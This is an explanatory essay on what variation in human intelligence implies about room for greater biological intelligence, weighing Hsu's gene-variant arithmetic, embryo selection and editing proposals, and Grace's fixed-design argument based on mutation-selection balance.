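# Brain size, heritable ability and exceptional people: what human variation shows about room for greater biological intelligence

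## The question and the measures it depends on

People differ in how well they reason, learn and remember, and these differences are stable enough for tests to rank people fairly consistently. Some researchers think this variation shows that a brain could be far more capable than any person's has been so far, while others think it tells us very little about that. The dispute draws on psychology, genetics and brain research. A few writers on AI have joined it to learn how quickly machines might go from ordinary human ability to the level of the most able people.

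The mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957), who worked on quantum theory, game theory, the atomic bomb and early computers, is a recurring case in this discussion. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), his obituary in LIFE magazine, quoted Hans Bethe, the physicist who directed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe said he had at times wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's indicated "a species superior to that of man."

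Bethe's remark is false if taken literally, since von Neumann had human parents and a daughter, but it could be true in a looser sense. He might have inherited an unusually good combination of gene variants (versions of a site in the DNA) that other people also carry, in which case an even better combination ought to be possible. His brain might have been an ordinary human one with unusually few faults, in which case there may not be much left to fix. Or his brain might have been organised in some new way, which is closest to what Bethe's words suggest.

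### Three kinds of headroom

Headroom here means the gap between a specified level of ability and the highest level a specified kind of brain could reach. Much of the disagreement about headroom comes from people choosing different starting levels or different kinds of brain.

About one person in six scores at least 15 points above average on an IQ test, so human brains can clearly do better than the average one.

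A much stronger claim is that there is headroom above the best person so far using only variants that people already carry. Reaching it would take only a combination that nobody has yet had. Suppose that a trait depends on 20 sites in the DNA, that each site has a good and a poor version, and that each person gets one or the other by the toss of a coin. In a village of 500 people, the best person will typically have 16 or 17 good versions. All 20 are present in the village, but only about one child in a million would get the full set. Hsu (2014) argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* that human intelligence has a great deal of this kind of headroom. His critics would question, in large part, whether ability behaves like the coin tosses.

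There is also headroom above any human, using a changed brain design, such as a brain too large for a human skull or one with different wiring. Changes of design have happened before. Hsu notes that two people differ at roughly 1 in 1,000 sites in their DNA, and a human and a chimpanzee at roughly 1 in 100. But differences among living people are poor evidence of how much further such changes could go because, as far as anyone knows, no living person has a changed design. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, leaves open how far above humans intelligence could reach.

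### Spread, correlation and the general factor

The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. If the men of a town average 175 centimetres in height with an SD of 7, a man of 182 centimetres is one SD above the average, or +1 SD. If their heights follow the bell-shaped normal curve, he is taller than about 84% of them. IQ tests use an average of 100 and an SD of 15, so a score of 130 is +2 SD, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

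Correlation measures how closely two quantities go together. It runs from 0, for no relation, to 1, for perfect agreement, and is negative when one quantity falls as the other rises. If vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.5, people at +2 SD in vocabulary will average +1 SD in arithmetic. Squaring the correlation gives the variance explained, the share of the variance (the SD squared) in one quantity that goes with differences in the other. At a correlation of 0.5 the share is 25 per cent, so among people with identical vocabulary scores, arithmetic scores would still have an SD of about 13 points, against 15 in the whole population.

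In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that scores on cognitive tests all correlate positively with one another. Somebody who is good at defining words, for example, will probably also be better than average at copying a pattern with blocks. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies and found the same positive correlations in every one. The general factor, or g, is the statistical component that the tests share. Hsu describes it geometrically, with each person plotted as a point and one axis for each test. The points form a stretched cloud, something like a rugby ball, and a person's g is their position along its long axis.

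In a varied set of tests, g accounts for about 40 per cent of the differences between people. The other 60 per cent comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skill at particular tests, and error. A person could therefore be exceptional at mental arithmetic but have a much less unusual g. Deary and colleagues note that nobody knows what causes g, although two quite different sets of tests will rank people on it in much the same order.

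### Heritability and additive effects

Heritability is the share of variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences, within a particular population and its environments. Deary and colleagues pooled twin and family studies of people of all ages and estimated the heritability of cognitive test scores at about 50 per cent.

Heritability can change even if the genes stay the same. Suppose that half the variance in IQ is due to genetic differences and half to environmental ones. If better food and schooling then halved the environmental variance, heritability would rise from 50 to 67 per cent, though the effects of the genes had not changed. Heritability also describes differences between people, so a figure of 50 per cent does not mean that half of any one person's IQ came from their genes.

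A gene variant has an additive effect if its effect is the same whatever other variants a person carries. If variant A adds one point and variant B adds two, a person with both gains three. If B works only in people who also have A, the two interact, and adding up their separate effects gives the wrong answer. Hsu writes the general case as:

y = Σ gᵢxᵢ + Σ gᵢgⱼzᵢⱼ + … + ε

Here y is a person's ability, gᵢ is the version the person has at site i, and xᵢ is the additive effect of that site. The term zᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having particular versions at sites i and j together, the dots stand for more complicated interactions, and ε covers environment and other noise. Hsu's argument that existing variants could produce much greater ability depends on the first sum dominating, even in people with far more favourable variants than anyone has now.

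### Four things that noise can mean

People who hold the opposing view often say that human differences are noise around a fixed design. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) wrote that the smartest humans "could be better instantiations of the same design", and compared them to rocket cars that happen to be in working order. "Noise" can mean at least four things here, each with different implications for how much room there is for greater biological intelligence.

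**Harmful mutations.** Each generation brings new mutations, and natural selection takes time to remove the harmful ones. AI Impacts notes that the resulting variation between people depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm done by an average mutation. This variation would exist however hard the brain was to improve. Because parents pass these mutations on, they count towards heritability, so high heritability is not evidence against a fixed design. The variation also doesn't rule out ability above that of the best person so far, because everyone carries some harmful mutations and a person with none might well do better.

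**Chance in development.** Chance affects some details of how a brain grows, such as which of two neighbouring cells forms a connection. Identical twins give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The correlation between twins' scores, without squaring, is the share of variance they have in common, and the same is true for two sittings of one test. Hsu gives a correlation of 0.82 for identical twins who grew up together, from 1,684 pairs, and of 0.9 to 0.95 for one person who takes a test twice. So twins with the same genes and the same home do not share about 18 per cent of the variance, and test error accounts for 5 to 10 percentage points of that. The remaining 8 to 13 per cent corresponds to an SD of about four to five and a half IQ points. This overstates the effect of chance in development, because it also includes the effects of any illness or teacher that only one twin had.

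This estimate is unreliable because it compares figures from different studies. In a British sample that Hsu also lists, identical twins correlate at only 0.67, which would leave seven or eight points. People do not pass good luck in development on to their children, but a lucky person is still evidence of what human genes can produce.

Food, disease and schooling also affect test scores, and they can shift a whole population's scores at once. Hsu cites rises in raw scores of as much as 2 standard deviations over roughly a century, and notes that American adults in 1900 had spent an average of about seven years in school. Better conditions would presumably help the average person more than the most fortunate. Von Neumann was the son of a wealthy financier and was tutored by a leading mathematician, so he probably had less to gain than most.

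**Test error** also affects scores, through lucky guesses and what Deary and colleagues call "just having a good day". The retest correlations that Hsu gives imply that this error has an SD of roughly three to five points. It offers no headroom, since it has nothing to do with how good anyone's brain is. But it makes the highest scorers look more able, on average, than they are, because researchers select them after the test and some of them were lucky. At a retest correlation of 0.9, people who scored 160 will average about 154 the next time.

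### IQ as a rank scale

To set the scale of an IQ test, psychologists give it to a norming sample, a group that resembles the population. They rank people by the number of questions they got right, then convert each rank into a score on a normal curve.

Suppose that on a test of 60 questions the middle person gets 40 right, the person ahead of 84 per cent of the sample gets 47, and the person ahead of 98 per cent gets 52. Their IQs are 100, 115 and 130. The two gaps are both 15 IQ points because IQ scores are assigned by rank to fit a normal curve. The gaps in correct answers are seven and five, and a different set of questions would have produced different gaps.

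An IQ score is therefore a statement of rank. Under a normal curve, the ranks thin out very fast:

| IQ | Distance from average | People at or above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | +1 SD | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | +2 SD | about 1 in 44 |
| 145 | +3 SD | about 1 in 740 |
| 160 | +4 SD | about 1 in 31,600 |
| 175 | +5 SD | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | +6 SD | about 1 in 1 billion |

The table doesn't show how much better a person at +6 SD thinks than a person at +4 SD, and the two might be nearly equal or far apart. Rankings of runners have the same limitation, but runners can also be timed. AI Impacts gives the fastest runners as about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and about four times as fast over a mile, so rank alone reveals little about the size of the lead. Thinking in general has no comparable measure. Some parts of cognitive tests do have natural units, such as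 reaction time in milliseconds or the number of digits a person can repeat backwards. Researchers could use these to predict how a person at +8 SD would perform, but only by assuming that the correlations found among ordinary people still hold at that level.

Even a person's rank becomes guesswork at the extremes. A norming sample of 2,000 people will contain about three people above +3 SD and usually nobody above +4 SD. A test-maker would need a sample of about 316,000 to get ten people above +4 SD, and ten billion, more than the number of people alive, to get ten above +6 SD. The test also can't rank people who answer every question correctly, since they all get the same top score.

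Giving young children a test meant for older students helps somewhat. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running American project, identified a group at about the 1 in 10,000 level by giving the SAT, a college entrance exam, to children under 13. Scores much beyond that level depend on the assumption that the normal curve, which fits well in the middle, also fits at extremes where nobody has checked it.

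An IQ of 300 would be 13.3 SD above the average. On the normal curve, about one person in 10⁴⁰ would score that high, but only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. As a rank, then, 300 just means "ahead of everybody", and so would 250 or 1,000. An older definition of IQ is mental age divided by actual age, multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performs like an average 18-year-old scores 300. But test performance stops rising with age in early adulthood, so this definition gives no sensible figure for adults.

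In Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, a popular version of his paper, Hsu wrote of IQs "of order 1,000", and conceded that scores may have no meaning in that range. He got the figure by estimating how many standard deviations' worth of favourable gene variants a single person could carry, and converting them into IQ points. A maize breeder can check a similar estimate by weighing the oil in the kernels, but nobody could check an IQ of 1,000 with a direct measurement like that.

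### Three views

The first view, held by Hsu, is that ordinary variation shows unused room for greater intelligence, because genetic variants that people already carry could combine into a brain far more capable than the best so far. The fixed-design view is that people share one brain design and differ mainly in how well each brain turned out. The ceiling view is that the most able people are already near the limit of what a human brain can do. Someone could hold both the fixed-design and ceiling views and still believe that a changed design would produce brains far more capable than any human's.

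## First view: ordinary variation shows unused room

Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, thinks existing gene variants could produce a person as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond a normal human. He bases this on a short calculation about how many favourable variants people have and how many they could have.

### Hsu's calculation

In the village from the previous section, where each person had 20 coin tosses, the average villager had 10 good versions. The SD was about 2.2, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so someone with all 20 good versions would be about 4.5 SD above average. With 80 sites, the average would be 40 and the SD about 4.5, so someone with all 80 good versions would be about 9 SD above average. Quadrupling the number of sites quadruples the possible gain but only doubles the SD, so the best possible person is more SDs above average when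 more sites affect the trait.

Hsu puts the number of sites affecting cognitive ability, N, at about 10,000, and assumes that their effects are small and approximately additive. He takes the population SD to be roughly √N, or 100 favourable variants. If von Neumann was at +6 SD, he had about 600 more favourable variants than the average person. Someone with all 10,000 would be at roughly +100 SD (N/√N = √N).

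This calculation works if the two versions at each site are equally common, but only because two simplifications cancel out. The SD of the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses is 50, not 100. The average person also already has 5,000 of the good versions, which leaves 5,000 to gain, not 10,000. Dividing 5,000 by 50 still gives 100 SDs, but von Neumann's surplus would be 300 variants, not 600.

### How the answer depends on frequency

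Hsu says that he leaves the frequency of the variants out of this calculation "for simplicity", but it makes a large difference. Suppose that a fraction p of people have the unfavourable version at each site. The average person then has Np unfavourable versions, with an SD of √(Np(1 − p)). Someone with none of them is above the average by this many SD:

Np / √(Np(1 − p)) = √(Np / (1 − p))

When p is 0.5, this equals √N, which gives the 100 SD. But elsewhere in the same paper Hsu describes the variants as "moderately rare" and mostly negative in effect, and uses a toy model with p at 0.1. In that model the average person has 1,000 unfavourable variants, the SD is 30, and the best type is about 33 SD above the mean. The table gives the results for 10,000 sites at several frequencies.

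| Frequency of unfavourable version | Average number per person | SD, in variants | Distance from average to best type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 100 SD |
| 20% | 2,000 | 40 | 50 SD |
| 10% | 1,000 | 30 | 33 SD |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 10 SD |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 3 SD |

For rare variants, the distance is close to the square root of the number of unfavourable variants the average person carries. If that number is 1,000, there is a lot of room above the best person so far. If it is 10, about one person in 22,000 already has none of them, and no room of this kind is left.

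Hsu tried to estimate the number from the DNA of several thousand people. Pairs of people who differ more in ability should also differ at more sites, and he found about 40 extra differences for each SD. By his formula, this implies about 1,600 unfavourable variants in the average person, and between 8,000 and 16,000 sites if p is between 0.1 and 0.2. But the method was very noisy. Two people in the sample typically differed at 261,000 of the tested sites, give or take 1,500. Even after averaging over many pairs, the remaining noise was 50 to 100 sites, more than the signal. In his slides, *Genetic architecture of intelligence from SNP*, Hsu gives nearly the same figure, 39, and warns of "many caveats".

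The estimate is more useful as an upper limit, since an N far above 10,000 should have produced a clear signal. The lower limit comes from small genetic studies, which found little. If only a few variants affected ability, each would need a large effect, and small studies would have detected them easily. In Nautilus, Hsu notes that the largest effect anyone had found by 2014 was less than one IQ point. He concludes that there must be at least thousands of variants.

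Some other simplifications also change the result:

- The calculation treats all differences in ability as genetic. If only half the variance is genetic, the genetic SD is about 0.71 of the ordinary one, and 33 SD becomes about 24.
- It gives every variant the same effect. Unequal effects reduce the distance, because a few strong variants then account for much of the spread.
- It gives each person one copy of each site. People have two copies of most sites, and counting both would raise the figures by about 40 per cent.

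On Hsu's own assumptions, 100 SD is probably too high, but his main conclusion doesn't depend on that figure. Unless the effects are extremely unequal, the best type in the toy model is still well beyond +6 SD.

At every site in the toy model, a person of the best type has the version that 90 per cent of people have. A supporter of the fixed-design view could reasonably describe the result as a normal human brain with nothing wrong with it.

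### Why random mating would never produce the best type

In the toy model, a person has a 0.9 chance of having the good version at each site, so the chance of having it at all 10,000 is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁸. The luckiest of the 10¹¹ or so people who have ever lived would be about 6.7 SD above the mean and would still lack the good version at around 800 sites.

Waiting longer would not help much. Each parent passes on a random half of their DNA, so an exceptional person's child gets the other half from a partner who is probably much closer to average. Random mating also leaves each variant roughly as common as before, so the odds of producing an exceptional person stay about the same in the next generation.

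Selection does change the frequencies, which is how breeders have moved maize and chickens far outside their original range. Editing the DNA would be more direct. With either method, a person could surpass everyone so far without having the best type. In the toy model, replacing 200 of the average person's 1,000 unfavourable variants would make them match the luckiest person who has ever lived. Replacing 360 would put them at +12 SD, twice as far above average as Hsu's guess for von Neumann.

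Hsu later made a more cautious version of the argument in a blog post, *this is for pz meyers* (2016), replying to the biologist PZ Myers. Myers had ridiculed the idea in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (Freethought Blogs, 2016). Hsu put the frequency of a typical unfavourable variant at 10 per cent or more, so that each person has many hundreds or thousands of them. He claimed that changing all or most of them would raise a person by "many standard deviations", without saying how many.

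Hsu (2016) also made a much smaller estimate, based on about 80 variants that geneticists had already found. He put their effects at perhaps a tenth to a quarter of an IQ point each and suggested a possible gain of 10 to 15 points, though multiplying out his range gives 8 to 20. These effects are smaller than in the toy model, where each variant would be worth half a point if all the variance were genetic. If most variants are as weak as the known ones, there must be more of them to produce the differences we see, and the best possible combination would be even further above average.

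### Pushing a varying property past the human range

A simpler argument doesn't require counting variants. People differ in properties such as brain size, and those differences seem to correlate with differences in ability. If nothing about thinking itself limits such a property to its human maximum, increasing it further should produce greater ability.

A commenter signing as "Carl" responded on Econlib (2013) to a post in which the economist Bryan Caplan doubted that machines would become superintelligent. Carl pointed out that a brain with ten times as many neurons would be far beyond the observed human range. He added that no one has all the genetic variants that increase intelligence, and that someone who did would be well past the smartest people observed.

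Ten times as many neurons would require a change in the brain's design, which a full set of favourable variants would not. The argument about neurons therefore depends on a pattern within the human range continuing far beyond it.

The genetic half of the argument also appears in an academic paper, Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), on what would happen if parents using IVF chose among embryos by their DNA. Shulman and Bostrom expect selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next few decades, although large effects could build up over generations. They think very large changes would be possible if scientists learned to make sperm and eggs from stem cells.

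Stem cells would allow several rounds of selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. A laboratory could choose the best embryos, make sperm and eggs from their cells, combine these into new embryos and choose again. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with describing the current form of this idea in 2009. According to the same page, it could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations in a fraction of a human generation, and might lead to superintelligence. The main technical obstacle is making the sperm and eggs. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also lists better biological brains as one route to superintelligence, according to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book.

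A gain of several SD is much smaller than one of 33 or 100 SD, but it would still be enough to surpass the best person so far if the starting embryos were well above average or selection continued for enough rounds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, also claims in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that there is "great visible headroom" above the human level. He infers this mainly from how badly people think, rather than from how much they differ. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, for example, and he notes that people play chess and write programs with brains that evolved for other purposes. This is an argument for headroom in a changed design, and it would hold even if everyone were equally intelligent.

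Yudkowsky is fairly sceptical about what we can learn from variation in brain size. He gives its correlation with IQ as about 0.3, and warns that childhood nutrition or disease could account for some of that. Von Neumann was far more than twice as productive as an average person but did not seem to need a brain twice as large. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that other factors can matter a great deal, rather than as evidence of huge returns from slightly larger brains. He also notes that a 25 per cent larger brain can't automatically produce superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large.

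He does accept that the simpler argument may hold at much larger sizes. Babies with very large heads would have trouble passing through the birth canal, which would explain why nobody has a brain three times the normal size, even if such a brain would be superintelligent. If so, childbirth limits human brain size, and the maximum we see is not evidence of a limit on thinking.

### GeneSmith and kman's version

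The most detailed recent version of the genetic argument is *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), by GeneSmith and kman, two pseudonymous writers on the forum LessWrong. They propose editing hundreds of variants in an embryo's DNA, arguing that choosing among embryos is not enough. By their estimate, the best of 10 embryos would average about 6 IQ points above the parents, the best of 100 about 10.5, and the best of 500 about 12. The gains flatten because each extra point requires a much luckier embryo. Editing does not depend on luck, and they estimate that 500 edits using current data would add about 50 points.

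Their strongest claim is that 300 edits could give someone "a higher predisposition towards genius than anyone that has ever lived". Achieving this would require a million genomes with matching IQ scores, to show more accurately which variants matter. They also think that a person's starting IQ would make almost no difference to the gain, because even a very intelligent person has thousands of variants that lower IQ.

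The luckiest person so far would have a genetic advantage of about 70 to 100 IQ points over the average, depending on whether half or all of the variance is genetic. To match that starting from an average embryo, 300 edits would each need to add between a quarter and a third of a point. Their 500 edits with current data add only a tenth of a point each on average. Changing the strongest variants first would make the early edits better than average, but the 300-edit claim still depends on extra data that did not exist when they wrote.

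GeneSmith and kman produced the 50-point estimate by ranking variants by their estimated effects and adding them up. They allowed for uncertainty about which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect. They also corrected for the poor quality of the IQ test in UK Biobank, a large British health database, where scores from two sittings correlate at only 0.61. These adjustments are sensible, but the result is still a sum of separate estimates, and nobody has tested it by editing an embryo. By GeneSmith's account, the record in 2025 was about 10 cumulative edits in stem cells.

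In March 2025 they corrected some of their other figures. With better software, their estimates of the benefits for disease fell. They also cut the estimated gain in life expectancy to a third of the earlier figure after finding that they had misread how a study reported its effects. GeneSmith was raising money for a gene-editing company at the time, which is a reason to treat the more optimistic numbers with some care.

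They are more cautious about what anyone should do. They believe animal breeding shows that it is possible to go tens of SD beyond any natural genome, but breeders have many generations to discover problems. They recommend keeping the first edited people roughly within the natural human range, which would also mean that those people provided little evidence about ability beyond it.

### What the argument assumes

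The genetic argument needs four premises, and later sections test each of them.

1. **There are many variants, and people have many of the unfavourable ones.** A large number of sites is not enough by itself. As the table shows, the unfavourable versions must also be common enough for the average person to have hundreds of them.

2. **The variants cause the differences in ability.** A variant that is more common among high scorers might do nothing itself. It could simply be near another variant that matters, because people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. It could also be more common in families that give their children a better education. Editing a variant of either kind would achieve nothing.

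3. **The effects keep adding up far outside the observed range.** Hsu argues that sexual reproduction favours additive effects, since it keeps breaking up combinations of variants that only work together. He also points out that related people resemble each other in IQ roughly in proportion to the DNA they share, although he accepts that this does not prove additivity. All of this evidence comes from people within a few SD of the average. Going slightly beyond von Neumann would require the pattern to continue a little further than anyone has observed, while +33 SD would require it to continue about five times as far.

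4. **There is no prohibitive cost.** Variants that help with intelligence could harm health or fertility. Slate Star Codex's *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) makes the point that a variant with no drawbacks should already have spread to everyone if it raised intelligence enough to help people reproduce. A variant worth a fraction of an IQ point might do too little for natural selection to spread it quickly, so its rarity isn't proof of a hidden cost. GeneSmith and kman reply to the general worry by noting that the genetic risks of different diseases are mostly unrelated, and that where they are related, reducing one usually reduces the other. That is reassuring about editing for health, but it doesn't show that large increases in intelligence would be equally free of side effects.

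## Second view: people differ in how well one design was built

Human brains have the same main parts, connected in much the same way, yet some people easily do things that others can't do at all. Yudkowsky took the similarity to mean that the human range of intelligence is narrow. Grace replied that we can infer very little from it, because two brains with the same design can work very differently if one has more faults. Her reply and the AI Impacts page on the human range are the main statements of the fixed-design view.

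### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences) argues that people usually picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end and nothing marked to the right of them. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Yudkowsky thought any genetic differences between them were "engine tweaks", far smaller than those between the village idiot and a chimpanzee.

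Others would draw the line differently. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he said Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky also describes a rival scale, which Shulman had noticed among some academics, that rises in roughly equal steps from mouse to chimpanzee, village idiot, average person, professor and so on up to Einstein.

Part of the disagreement is about what the line measures. In a discussion of the essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon distinguished the effort it takes to design a mind from what that mind can accomplish. Measured by effort, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is obviously much larger than the gap between two humans, since evolution took far longer to produce it. She thought this was less obvious for accomplishment, especially if we compare the amounts of technological innovation that Einstein,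 the village idiot and a chimpanzee can manage by absolute differences rather than ratios.

Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would look very different. He also didn't want to measure intelligence by accomplishments, because they depend so much on circumstances. If one of two identical Einsteins spent his life in an asylum, he would seem much less intelligent than the other. Yudkowsky added that if a virus killed enough able people to lower the average by one standard deviation, the next generation would still have physicists, drawn from people who would otherwise have done less demanding work.

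### Rocket cars

Grace disputed an inference that people sometimes draw from Yudkowsky's scale. They reason that if the slowest and the smartest people have almost identical brains, it can't be very hard to turn one kind of mind into the other, and anyone who built the first would soon have the second.

She asks you to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some can do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely move. You are building your own car, which is slightly slower than the slowest one there. Because the cars in the yard are so similar, you might expect that once yours reaches two miles an hour, it will soon reach hundreds.

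This would be a mistake, because a rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work that a fast rocket car needs, and your car doesn't. Grace estimates that fixing the rocket car would take an afternoon of tinkering, while developing your car into a fast rocket car would take two centuries. Similarly, an exceptionally able person may have an ordinary human brain with fewer faults, and everyone else's brain may already contain most of the same design work.

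Grace also gives a more extreme example. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's. It is easy to build a machine that thinks as well as a dead person, but nobody thinks this makes it easy to build one that thinks like a living person.

She also argues that harmful mutations would make people differ in ability however hard the design was to improve. She makes an exception if the harm from a typical mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain. This could be true if, for instance, brains that tolerate random damage well are also easy to improve in small steps.

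Grace's argument requires only a reasonable chance that mutations could cause most of the differences between people. She doesn't claim to know that they do. Suppose you think brains are equally likely to be easy or hard to improve, and you are sure that people would differ widely if brains were easy to improve. If there is a 90 per cent chance that mutations would make people differ just as widely even if brains were hard to improve, then seeing the differences should raise your confidence that brains are easy to improve from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. If that chance were 10 per cent, your confidence should rise to 91 per cent.

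### How wide the human range is

AI Impacts accepts that human brains are very similar but thinks that human performance covers a wide range compared with the whole range of performance below it. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored 0 and someone scored 100. Most of these people were good enough to enter the field, so the range in the whole population is presumably wider.

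This evidence is fairly weak. AI Impacts notes that training, or abilities other than general intelligence, might explain some of the differences. The Putnam scores also depend on how hard the questions are, and far fewer people would have scored zero on easier ones.

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) raises a different objection. Mutations may well explain why people differ, but not how the gap between an average person and Einstein could be large compared with that between a mouse and an average person. The post tentatively answers that humans might be so far beyond other animals that even a badly damaged human brain is better than a chimpanzee's. On an imaginary scale for all animals, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200.

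This is hard to check because nobody has a scale of that kind. The nearest thing is probably the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Slate Star Codex gives it as 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and humans if we compare ratios (5 and 3), but smaller if we compare differences (2 and 5). Someone could therefore use these numbers to defend either Yudkowsky's line or Hofstadter's.

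Slate Star Codex also suggests how people's abilities could differ even if nobody's brain had any faults. It compares the brain to a girl's powerful gaming computer, which her parents have locked so that it only runs Minecraft, a game about building things from blocks. When she needs a calculator, she builds a very slow one out of blocks. Human brains may be similarly bad at chess and arithmetic because they evolved to do other things, and some people may be better at using the underlying power. But then people should be about equally good at tasks that suit the brain, such as recognising objects and steering around them, and Slate Star Codex points out that people vary a lot as drivers.

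AI Impacts studied the range of human skill to find out how quickly machines would cross it. Machines took around 40 years to go from amateur to world-class play in chess and draughts and around 25 to cover most of the human range in Go, but only two or three to get from a lower champion's level to the top in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Progress was much faster on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 people solved 66 per cent of the test grids they attempted, and that the best AI score as of May 2025 was 3 per cent. By early 2026 AI systems had passed the human average and one had scored 85 per cent, according to a LessWrong post, *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*. One test like this shows very little about the width of the human range, because passing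 the average is not the same as crossing from the worst people to the best. Even the average is uncertain. The post puts it at 53 per cent or lower for the puzzles used to rank AI systems, and notes that people had 90 minutes and earned money for each solution, which gave them a reason to skip the hard ones. An AI system's score can also depend heavily on its supporting software. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, the same system scores 62.7 per cent on the next test in the series with one set of software and 99.9 per cent with another.

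### How harmful mutations build up

Grace and AI Impacts rely on mutation-selection balance, a standard result in population genetics. Maxwell's *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics* retells the geneticist Hermann Muller's 1950 explanation of it, in which a delivery company buys two new trucks a year and each truck lasts three years. The fleet grows to six trucks and stays there, because two then wear out each year.

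Let U be the average number of new harmful mutations per person in each generation. Let s be the fraction by which each one lowers fitness, which here means the average number of surviving children. Suppose U = 1, s = 0.01, and the population starts with no harmful mutations.

1. In the next generation, people carry one harmful mutation each on average.
2. People with a particular mutation have 1 per cent fewer surviving children, so selection removes about 1 per cent of the copies in each generation.
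3. When people carry an average of 10, selection removes 0.1 per person and one new mutation arrives, so the average rises by 0.9.
4. When people carry an average of 100, selection removes one per person and one new mutation arrives, so the average stops rising.

In general, the average number of harmful mutations per person stops rising when the losses, s times that number, equal the gains, U. The average person then carries U/s harmful mutations. The number rises slowly. In this example, it would reach about 63 after 100 generations and 95 after 300, and 300 generations take at least 7,500 years.

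Milder mutations last longer, so people carry more of them. If s were 0.1, the average person would have 10, and if s were 0.001, they would have 1,000. The total loss of fitness is about the same either way, because the more numerous mutations each do less harm. If every mutation lowers fitness by the same percentage, average fitness is e^(−U) times that of a person with no harmful mutations, or about 37 per cent for U = 1. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* gives both formulas and credits them to Kimura and Maruyama, and to Haigh.

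Neither formula depends on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so Grace thinks we would see a range of abilities whether that is hard or easy.

### The square-root result

The balance gives only the average number of harmful mutations per person, L. Some people inherit fewer. If the mutations are rare and each is inherited independently of the others, the number per person follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its average, so the SD is √L.

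If the mutations all have equal effects, a person with none of them has L fewer than the average person. The SD is √L mutations, so this person is √L SDs above average. The chance of having none is e^(−L).

| Average number of harmful mutations (L) | Distance from average to mutation-free type | People who already have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 SD | about 1 in 3 |
| 9 | 3 SD | about 1 in 8,100 |
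| 25 | 5 SD | about 1 in 72 billion |
| 100 | 10 SD | about 1 in 10⁴³ |

At L = 9, a city of a million people would have about 120 residents with no harmful mutations. They would be as able as this design allows, apart from differences in upbringing and luck, and removing mutations from other people would only produce more people like them. (The normal curve would put 1 person in 740 at +3 SD, but a Poisson distribution is lopsided when L is small, because nobody can have fewer than zero mutations.)

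At L = 25, one or two of the roughly 10¹¹ people who have ever lived would have had no harmful mutations. At L = 100, even the person with the fewest would have carried about 40, which would put them 6 SD above average and 4 SD below the mutation-free type.

The same is true of the rocket cars. If they have one fault each on average, about a third have none, and the fastest cars in the yard show how fast the design can go. If they have 100 faults each, nobody has ever seen a rocket car in full working order, and a car without faults might be far faster than any in the yard.

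So the fixed-design view can imply that people could be much more intelligent than anyone has been so far. Its arithmetic is much the same as the first view's, since Hsu's calculation gives almost the same square root when the unfavourable variants are rare.

### Putting real numbers in

Estimates of L, the average number of harmful mutations a person carries, have risen enormously. Muller thought it was eight, which would put the mutation-free type less than 3 SD above average. Maxwell cites a current estimate of 12,000 to 13,000, with smaller effects on average. The square root of that is about 110, but the mutation-free type would be fewer than 110 SD above average because the mutations have very unequal effects. For example, if a person carries 100 mutations on average, and 10 of these are ten times as harmful as the other 90, the mutation-free type is about 5.8 SD above average, compared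 with 10 SD if all the effects were equal.

In *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020), Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens work through a case in between. They suppose that 5 per cent of the genome is functional, meaning that a mutation there can do harm, and that a single copy of a harmful mutation lowers fitness by half a per cent. The average person then carries 320 harmful mutations. The chance of carrying none is about 1 in 10¹³⁹, and they conclude that no such person will ever exist. They put the fittest of a billion people at about 5 SD above average, slightly below the 6 SD that a normal curve would give. On their figure, this person would still carry about 230 harmful mutations.

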